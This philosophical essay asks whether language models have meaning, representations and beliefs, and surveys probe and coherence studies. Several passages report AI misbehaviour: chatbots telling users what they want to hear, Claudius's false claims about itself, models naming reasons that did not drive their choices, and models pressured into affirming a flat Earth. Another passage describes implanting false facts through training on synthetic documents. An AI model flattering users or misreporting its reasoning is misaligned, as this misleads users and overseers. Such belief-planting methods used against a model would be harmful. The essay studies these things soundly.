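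Whether the octopus's messages mean anything is a separate question from whether the octopus understands them. The man in Searle's room doesn't understand the notes he hands out, but people who read Chinese do. Many philosophers think words can refer through a community's use of them. Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, but people can refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to the poet. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) reports that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models, suggesting that whether a model's "Shakespeare" refers to the poet depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community.

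It is hard to say what a model would need in order to belong to a linguistic community. Burge's patient belongs because he means to use "arthritis" as others do and accepts correction. If a model also needs such intentions, we would have to know whether it has a mind before we could say whether its words refer.

### A name nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald first try to explain how a model's words could have meaning even if the model has no mind. They explore the view that language models resemble libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to him, because it comes from something an author wrote. They call this derivative meaning.

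A program that picked single words at random from a library would copy the meaning of each word. But if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", on one view the whole sentence would mean nothing, as if the wind had written it in sand. A language model's sentences can have derivative meaning, even when they are new, because its output depends on whether its training text was intelligible. It mostly produces sentences that people can understand because engineers train it on text that people can understand, and it would produce gibberish if they trained it on gibberish.

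A model whose words derive their meaning from human writing cannot give meaning to terms that had none in that writing. If Lacan's terms never had a definite content, a model trained on the work of all his followers would have no content to copy, however well it wrote in their style.

Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had used that name for him before, GPT-4 could not have copied its reference from the training text.

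Perhaps some person's intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- People who rated the model's answers might have given its words a purpose. But a model without this training could probably do the task too.
- Its builders might have intended its words to refer. But the same model would write the same text if they had built it only to measure how probable sentences are.
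- The user might have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text described. But the same request could have reached the model by chance.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but it seems to make too many things meaningful. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only before wet weather, English speakers could learn from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

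On the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for someone. So if the model's new name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, that is some evidence that the model has intentions, and beliefs along with them. The alternative is to deny that the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, and it seems quite plausible here, because the familiar words in the text describe Robespierre well enough for a reader to identify him. The name may only show that the descriptions belong together, like the letter x in algebra.

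### What a model represents

Goldstein and Levinstein look inside the model instead. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It still learned to suggest mostly legal moves.

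- **The system's inner states carry information about the world.** The researchers trained a probe, a separate program that sees only the numbers inside the model, to say whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.
- **The states affect what the system does.** When the researchers altered the numbers to change the colour of a square, the model suggested moves that suited the altered board.
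- **The states take part in something like ordinary reasoning.** The model played just as well in a quarter of the game that the researchers had left out of its training.
- **Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.** Here the evidence comes from GPT-3, an earlier model that worked only with text. After seeing numerical codes for some shades of red, it could work out which codes went with blues.
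- **The states arose through some form of selection.** Training keeps the settings that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive.

The evidence for the first two conditions is strong. The evidence for the third is weaker because, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, other researchers think the Othello model relies partly on thousands of separate rules of thumb. The model could also represent a square as black without believing that it is black, just as Tom, while daydreaming, can represent milk in the fridge without believing it is there.

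The conditions also suggest how a model would handle nonsense. Suppose engineers trained a model on everything written by the pupil who reveres "Blahbedy red". It would probably develop states that helped it predict when "blahbedy" came next. These states would carry information about her writing, but not about whether blahbedy red, because the phrase doesn't describe anything.

### Four standards for an inner belief

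Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a language model's inner state would need in order to count as something like a belief. They look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answers. | A probe sorts common facts well until the list includes sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". |
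| Coherence | The marks are logically consistent, and rewording a sentence makes no difference. | The model marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the marks works for every subject. | A method works for comparing numbers but not for the locations of cities. |
| Use | The marks guide what the model writes, as beliefs would. | Researchers change the mark on "Umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, and the model still recommends an umbrella in the rain. |

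The same two philosophers had observed this failure of accuracy in earlier work. They tested probes that had been right about more than 80 per cent of a set of common facts, and the figure fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original set but was not truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein think this problem will recur if researchers rely on accuracy and coherence alone. Researchers have to test accuracy on settled questions, where the true sentences are mostly also the ones that are easy to check online or that most Westerners believe. Each of these properties could be fairly coherent too. Use and uniformity help to rule them out, but uniformity is required partly for the observer's convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would be hard to interpret, but it might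 still have beliefs.

Requiring perfect coherence would also be too strict. Pierre gives different answers about "Londres" and "London", but he still has beliefs about the city. He can easily meet the standards because they come in degrees.

A probe would still label "Blahbedy red" true or false, because it turns any set of numbers into one of those labels. Suppose the label is "true". We have no fact to check that label against, but the model might well mark the sentence's denial as false and keep repeating the sentence to users. That would be evidence that the model treats "Blahbedy red" as true, which is also the most we could say of the pupil.

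Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can identify belief even when the sentence makes sense. A state could meet all four standards and still be what philosophers call acceptance, which is treating something as settled for a practical purpose. A defence lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted in court without believing in it. Her belief should change with the evidence, but what she accepts also depends on what she is trying to do. To tell the two apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the practical stakes separately and watch what happens. Friedman and Duede think the same is true of beliefs divided into fragments, like those Lewis had about Princeton.

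They also worry that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. In the Othello model, for example, probing for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probing for the player's own turn and the opponent's.

These are good reasons not to rely on a single measurement, but inner evidence is still needed. The second stage of training makes chatbots better at telling people what they want to hear. If a chatbot agrees with every user, its answers are a poor guide to anything it might believe. A reliable probe could show whether the chatbot internally marks the same sentence as true both when it agrees and when it disagrees. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires some evidence from behaviour, and Friedman and Duede are right that this evidence needs to come from many more situations than one question about an umbrella.

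### Does it act on what it represents?

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because a belief explains an action only if the agent also wants something. So an observer needs to find something that the model appears to be trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence in games. In one, a player proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or refuses. A chatbot that had already played the responder tended to make more generous offers when it became the proposer. They find better evidence in coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools. These can divide a large programming task into parts, write the code, test it and change the plan if the code fails.

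Against attributing beliefs to an agent, they note that users set its goals and that it starts each session without memories of earlier ones. Neither seems a strong reason to deny that it has beliefs. A builder who works to a client's plans still has beliefs, and a patient who could not form lasting memories would still believe things during a conversation. Whether an agent remembers earlier sessions also depends on its engineers, who could let it save notes.

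Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious difficulty. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave quite differently, and a belief that disappears when someone rephrases the question explains very little. They suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it does not believe. They conclude that the evidence about action is not decisive.

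If every inconsistent answer can count as a lie, no pattern of answers could show that the model lacks beliefs. The second suggestion is therefore testable only if there is some other sign of what the model believes, such as one that stays the same while its answers change.

### When is it right to attribute a belief?

Suppose that a chatbot has learned to say "Blahbedy red" and defends it fluently at any length. It also answers ordinary questions well.

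Lederman and Mahowald explain how an interpretationist could credit such a chatbot with ordinary beliefs. Attributing a belief is a good explanation if its predictions are accurate, cover many different situations and are easy to work out. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. These answers are easy to predict if you assume the model believes what you told it, but hard to predict from its internal settings. Even if the model invents an answer, such as that Lu teaches at Harvard, you can expect its other answers to fit, for example by placing Lu's office in Cambridge. A model that constantly contradicted itself about Lu would have no beliefs about Lu, and one that did so about everything would have no beliefs at all.

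The chatbot can therefore talk nonsense on one subject and still have beliefs about others. As with the pupil, we can predict that it will repeat and defend "Blahbedy red" by assuming only that it treats the sentence as true.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism (which he calls interpretivism) attributes too many mental states. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks that isn't what is really happening. Words such as "believe" and "want" suggest that a machine has the psychology of a living thing. David Chalmers proposes speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which explain behaviour as beliefs do but need not be real beliefs. DeVita thinks this notion captures too little, because a model may have rich states of its own that no version of human psychology describes.

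DeVita would instead describe a model by what it does with information. A question such as "What colour is the sky?" has a range of possible answers, which the model compares with its stored information. If the model gives a single correct answer, DeVita says it is in a K-state, which resembles knowledge. If it gives each answer a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, it is in a B-state, which resembles belief. He treats the answers as sets of possible worlds. "Blahbedy red" picks out no such set, so the chatbot could not be in a B-state with that content.

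DeVita's vacuum cleaner is a weak example against Lederman and Mahowald. If a short description of its sensors predicts its movements as well as attributing desires to it does, their test gives us no reason to say that it wants anything. DeVita also argues that "belief" is a poor term for machines because philosophers disagree about what belief is, but they disagree about human belief too, and we still use the word for people. His warning that the word can mislead is stronger, since a user who hears that a chatbot believes something may also assume that it cares whether it is right.

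Schwitzgebel also calls his dispositionalism "superficialism", because it sets aside underlying mechanisms. Chatbots have only some of the dispositions typical of a believer, and they may have no conscious experience. He uses "belief*" for a state that fits the pattern of belief apart from conscious experience. We could say that a machine believes* there is milk in the fridge without settling whether it is conscious. Belief* does not help with nonsense, however, because nobody can say what would surprise someone who believed, or believed*, that blahbedy red.

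*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares three general attitudes to machines. People who regard language models as mindless machines often argue that the models only predict words. Shevlin replies that one system can have several correct descriptions. We can describe how people sense temperature by its purpose, by how the body compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves involved, and none of these rules out the others. He adds that some mental concepts depend more than others on a system's internal workings. Nausea seems to require particular bodily mechanisms, but belief may not.

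The other two attitudes are that models merely play roles, and that they are minimal cognitive agents, with states that resemble beliefs to a limited degree. On the mindless-machine view, our chatbot believes neither its nonsense nor its sensible remarks about Lu. If it is playing a role, its character may be devoted to "Blahbedy red", as a character in a comedy might be. If it is a minimal agent, it may have some of the features of a believer, but the sentence would still be meaningless even if it had those features to a higher degree.

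### The actor and the character

When an actor plays a man who thinks he is Napoleon, the character has the delusion and the actor knows the script. Shevlin points out that we can usually predict what characters will do because people with minds write and perform them. If a language model has no mind, something else has to explain why it plays characters so well.

He considers comparing language models to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The story may make sense even though nobody planned it. The comparison suits early models, which often drifted from one voice to another. But it suits current chatbots less well, because engineers train them to keep a stable character and because the chatbots also search the web and respond to what users do.

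A character's reports about itself can still be false. Anthropic let a version of its chatbot Claude, called Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, though it had no body and could do neither.

So there are at least three candidates for the believer: the trained model, the agent in a single conversation and the character. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly look for representations in the model and for dispositions to act in the chatbot built on it. They also suggest that a model's fixed weights could store lasting representations, while the activations that change during a conversation are more like current thoughts. If one candidate has a belief, the others need not have it.

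Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play Cosmas, the monk who thought the Earth was flat, and the character says that it is flat and quotes Scripture. A probe might show that the model still represents "The Earth is round" as true, which would suggest that any belief about the Earth's shape belongs to the model rather than the character. The user could then ask Cosmas to plan a long sea voyage with whatever maps and tools he likes. If he plots the shortest course for a round Earth while insisting that it is flat, what he says doesn't reliably show what guides his planning. If he consistently plans for a flat Earth, and rejects a shorter route because it would take the ship over the edge, an interpretationist has some reason to say that the character believes the Earth is flat, regardless of the probe's result.

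## How coherent are language models' beliefs when tested?

Asking Cosmas to plan a voyage tests whether what he says about the Earth agrees with what he does. Researchers have run similar tests on many language models. A model can pass and still be wrong about the world, because the tests check only whether its answers cohere with each other. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may have no belief on the subject, may have a belief that changes easily, or may have started playing a role the user suggested.

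### One patient, sixteen questions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether an observer can predict what a model will do by crediting it with a single degree of belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on three subjects. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each subject had 500 cases, with 16 questions about each.

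One patient is a 70-year-old man who does not smoke and reports neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. Three of the questions ask how likely he is to have the disease. The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision, and 12 of these express four decisions in three different ways. For example, a model has to decide:

- whether to screen him, if it should do so when the probability that he is ill is at least 20 per cent;
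- whether to screen him, if missing the disease is four times as costly as a needless test;
- whether to accept a bet that wins four points if he is ill and loses one point if he is not.

If p is the probability that he is ill, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. So a model that is 15 per cent confident should say no to all three, and one that is 30 per cent confident should say yes to all three.

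Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer one number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then predicted its other answers from that number. They measured how often the predictions correctly ranked two cases for which the model's actual answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, the method also worked on a subject or a way of posing the decision that the researchers had not used to fit it.

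Asking for a probability was a good way to measure the belief. In the best models, that one answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined. It was less informative about the weaker models, whose decisions also depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. People who dislike gambling might do the same, so this inconsistency does not show that the weaker models have no beliefs.

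The scores measure only how well a model's answers agree with one another. A model that thought kidney disease was most common in healthy young people would score just as well if it acted on that opinion consistently. High scores also don't prove that a model believes anything. A simple calculator that worked out each patient's risk from age and weight, and compared it with the threshold, would get a perfect score on the medical test. The calculator could not also play Werewolf, however, and an interpretationist can reasonably treat the range of subjects as evidence that the models have beliefs. But every question required a single choice between two options, so the results may not apply to long tasks.

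Smolin and Wilder also studied how much a model's opinion varies between conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. We could say that the model has one unstable belief, or that each conversation involves an agent with a slightly different belief, and the experiment does not favour either description.

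### The reason a model gives

A language model may be unable to identify what decided its choices, even when those choices are easy to predict. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of decisions, the models compared two drugs graded low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They had to pick the drug that would help a patient most over five years and name the quality that mattered most. Each drug was better than the other in some respect, so neither was obviously the right choice.

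Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight a model gave to each quality, and another 100 to test the estimates. They presented the problems in five themes. Each problem had four versions, which varied the order of the qualities and swapped the two options. The models answered every version three times.

Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.8 for durability. Drug A is one grade better on efficacy, while drug B is two grades better on safety and one grade better on durability.

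- Efficacy contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 in favour of A.
- Safety contributes 1 × 2 = 2 in favour of B.
- Durability contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in favour of B.

B leads by 1.3, so the observer predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety. If the model answers "B. Durability", the observer was right about the choice, but the model has given a different reason.

Across the three main themes, the predicted choice was right 80.4 per cent of the time, but the quality the model named matched the prediction only 61.0 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two leading contributions were close. The reasons disagreed 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where these contributions were closest, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models were not naming qualities at random. In two control themes, Freedman and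 Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border, and the models named the irrelevant quality in no more than 0.3 per cent of cases.

When the two reasons disagreed, the estimated weights were usually the better guide to the model's choice. In 314 such cases from three of the experimental settings, removing the quality picked out by the weights changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for removing the quality the model had named.

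Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak belief in Schwitzgebel's superficial sense, limited to this kind of decision. That seems about right, because the weights might reflect a belief about what helps patients or only a tendency to favour some words over others. The choices were also rather unstable. Across versions and repetitions of the same problem, two answers gave the same option only 73 per cent of the time on average. The models' mistaken reasons are weaker evidence against belief, since people make the same kind of mistake.

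### Arguing models out of 2 + 2 = 4

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with language models at length, which nobody did in either of the previous experiments. Core beliefs, in their sense, are commitments that people normally keep even when they cannot answer an argument against them, because so much else depends on them. The framework propositions that Campbell took from Wittgenstein are an example. Sokol and colleagues chose five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings were real and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

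The models began by rejecting the false alternatives. The researchers gave them no evidence for these, but put them under pressure. Some of it was personal, such as the suggestion that the user and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. They also used a sceptical argument:

1. Everything the model says depends on training text that it has no way to check.
2. So it cannot show that its own reasoning is sound without relying on that reasoning.
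3. So it cannot justify rejecting any particular claim, including the claim that 2 + 2 = 5.

All eight older models gave in to personal pressure alone, typically within three to eight turns. Some newer models resisted it, and in some conversations they rejected the user's premises rather than give up a fact. But the researchers eventually got each of them to give in, often by using the sceptical argument and then criticising how the model defended itself.

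A model counted as giving in if it either affirmed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement, but these responses are quite different. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 to be vulnerable, it said that the Earth was flat. A model that suspends judgement after the sceptical argument is more like a student in her first seminar on Descartes who admits she cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 4 but still relies on arithmetic to check her change. People cannot show that their reasoning is sound without using it either, but they do not usually give up arithmetic.

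Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it did so in any of five runs, so their results show that a model can give in but not how often it does. They did not test people in the same conversations. They also describe their procedure inconsistently. According to the methods section, each conversation stopped once the model gave in, but according to the caption of the main results chart, every conversation continued for 20 turns and some models went back to the truth. The difference matters because someone who wavers under pressure and soon recovers has probably kept her belief.

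The study tests whether a model's answers stay the same during a conversation, and its results fit all three readings. The models may have no beliefs about the Earth's shape, or beliefs that they easily lose. But some answers look like a change of role. For example, after GPT-4o gave in, it described a flat world where the sun circles "like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room". The researchers told the models not to accept a claim merely hypothetically and did not count openly hypothetical answers, but a model could still have been pretending without saying so. Asking it to plan a voyage, as with Cosmas, might have shown whether it was pretending.

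### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also give a model a false belief, or something like one, and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts of four kinds, mainly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| A plausible event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. |
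| A possible event that the training data contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. |
| A technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| A claim that conflicts with basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

The study compared three ways to implant a false fact in a model: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the model's internal settings, and further training. Training worked best, and direct edits worked poorly. The training data mixed 40,000 invented documents that supported the false fact, such as news articles and textbooks, with the same number of ordinary web pages.

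One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used this fact by asking them for code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models generally used a false fact in such tasks whether they had learned it from a prompt or from documents, but they used facts that contradicted basic knowledge less reliably. The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue with them for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and argued back, though they were less firm about claims like the one about gravity. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

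The oven test measures internal coherence, since a model passes by applying a falsehood consistently. A model that sets every oven to 450°F gives fairly coherent answers about baking, even though that is too hot for most cakes. Nobody could devise such a test for "Blahbedy red".

The gravity example was less coherent. Doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter under the real inverse square law, but would reduce it to an eighth under an inverse cube law. The trained model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Lewis would call these two fragments, one active when the model calculates and the other when it looks for mistakes. The model might also have treated the physics problems as exercises set in an imaginary world. The cube law is presumably harder to hold consistently than the baking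 temperature because it conflicts with so much else, including what the model has learned about tides, planets and spacecraft.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to look inside the models. An ordinary probe usually classed all but the most blatant false facts as true, in both the prompted and the document-trained models. Yet the prompted models often abandoned those facts when challenged, which supports Friedman and Duede's warning about relying on probes alone. A stricter probe, used on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from truths. It failed with the documents' most plausible claims, namely all the events after the training data ended and three of the five earlier ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a difference the probe can detect may not indicate disbelief. For example, the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise,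 and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later attempt to get the benefits of document training from a prompt. A model was trained on documents that assume a false fact, with the fact itself stated in the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting belief still did not withstand a long argument.

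### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

A model may also define a term correctly and then misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, but it recognised this when asked about the result.

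"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes models that correctly answer questions that would show a person understands a concept, but get other examples of the concept wrong. It calls these failures potemkins, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A few good questions can test a person's understanding because people's mistakes are predictable. For example, they would expose someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if f* is the only human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on a keystone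 but differs from it elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also apply it. They used seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce its own and edit existing ones. The models classified about 28 per cent of the examples wrongly, and failed about 40 per cent of the time at each of the other two tasks. The researchers report the classification failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

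These figures measure agreement with outside standards, since the researchers or subject experts judged most of the answers. GPT-4o's assessment of its own rhyme is also evidence of internal incoherence. But the argument depends on the claim that no person could define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. A student who can recite "Force equals mass times acceleration" but has to guess which trolley will speed up more does roughly that. Most people can also recognise a good joke without being able to write one. So a potemkin may be a sign of half-understood belief rather than of no belief. If Burge is right, a speaker can have beliefs about sonnets while misapplying the word, though a model would first have to belong to the community that uses the word.

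Much more capable models have since replaced all seven, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence improved with capability, so rates of incoherence may be lower today. A change of role is a less likely explanation here than in the arguments about a flat Earth, because nobody asked the models to pretend.

### Is an incoherent model irrational?

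Calling these failures irrational assumes that a model ought to be coherent. A toaster has no duty to be consistent, and nobody blames it for lacking a view about Paris. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call such things arational, because the norms of rationality do not apply to them at all. They argue that some language models are arational and others are not:

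1. A false belief is defective just because it is false. Someone who falsely imagines that she is a chef has done nothing wrong, but if she believes it, she has made a mistake.
2. The first stage of training adjusts a model's inner states only to predict text, so a state that predicts well is not defective if it represents something false.
3. So a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world.
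4. Further training can reward truthful answers, which may give some of the model's states the job of being true. Those states can be beliefs.
5. Truths never contradict one another, so a model whose states have that job ought to be consistent.

The third step is doubtful. If Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with natural selection is right, a state could acquire the function of tracking the truth because doing so helps a model predict text. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. When people rate a chatbot's answers for truth, they can reward only what they think is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they may also reward flattery.

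Hofweber and colleagues also apply coherence to degrees of confidence. They measure a model's confidence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Suppose we ask a model whether it is raining in Paris, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest going to other replies. Its confidence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If we then ask whether it is not raining and it gives both answers the same probability, its confidence in that is 0.5, so the two figures add up to 1.25 rather than the 1 that coherence requires.

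The philosopher James Joyce showed why this is a fault in anything that aims at the truth. To measure how inaccurate a set of figures is, we take each figure's distance from 1 if its claim is true, or from 0 if it is false, then square the distances and add them up. A lower total means the figures are more accurate.

| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Inaccuracy if it is raining | Inaccuracy if it is not |
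|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whatever the weather turns out to be. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of figures, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. This gives a model a reason to be coherent only if it aims to be accurate.

Even if the norms apply, it is hard to tell whether a model is violating them. Models learn from text full of contradictions, so a model that gives inconsistent answers may be irrational or may have accurately learned what people write. Hofweber and colleagues contrast this with humans, who learn from a world without contradictions. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because people learn most of their history and geography from other people, who also contradict one another.

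Hofweber and colleagues propose training a model from scratch on text whose inconsistencies they control. They report that in a companion study of this kind, led by Peter Hase, the model's probabilities seemed to follow the amount of incoherence in its training text, but its revisions fell far short of what the rules of probability require. They take the first result as a sign that rational norms have some effect on the model, but a model that merely reproduced the patterns in its training text would show the same result.
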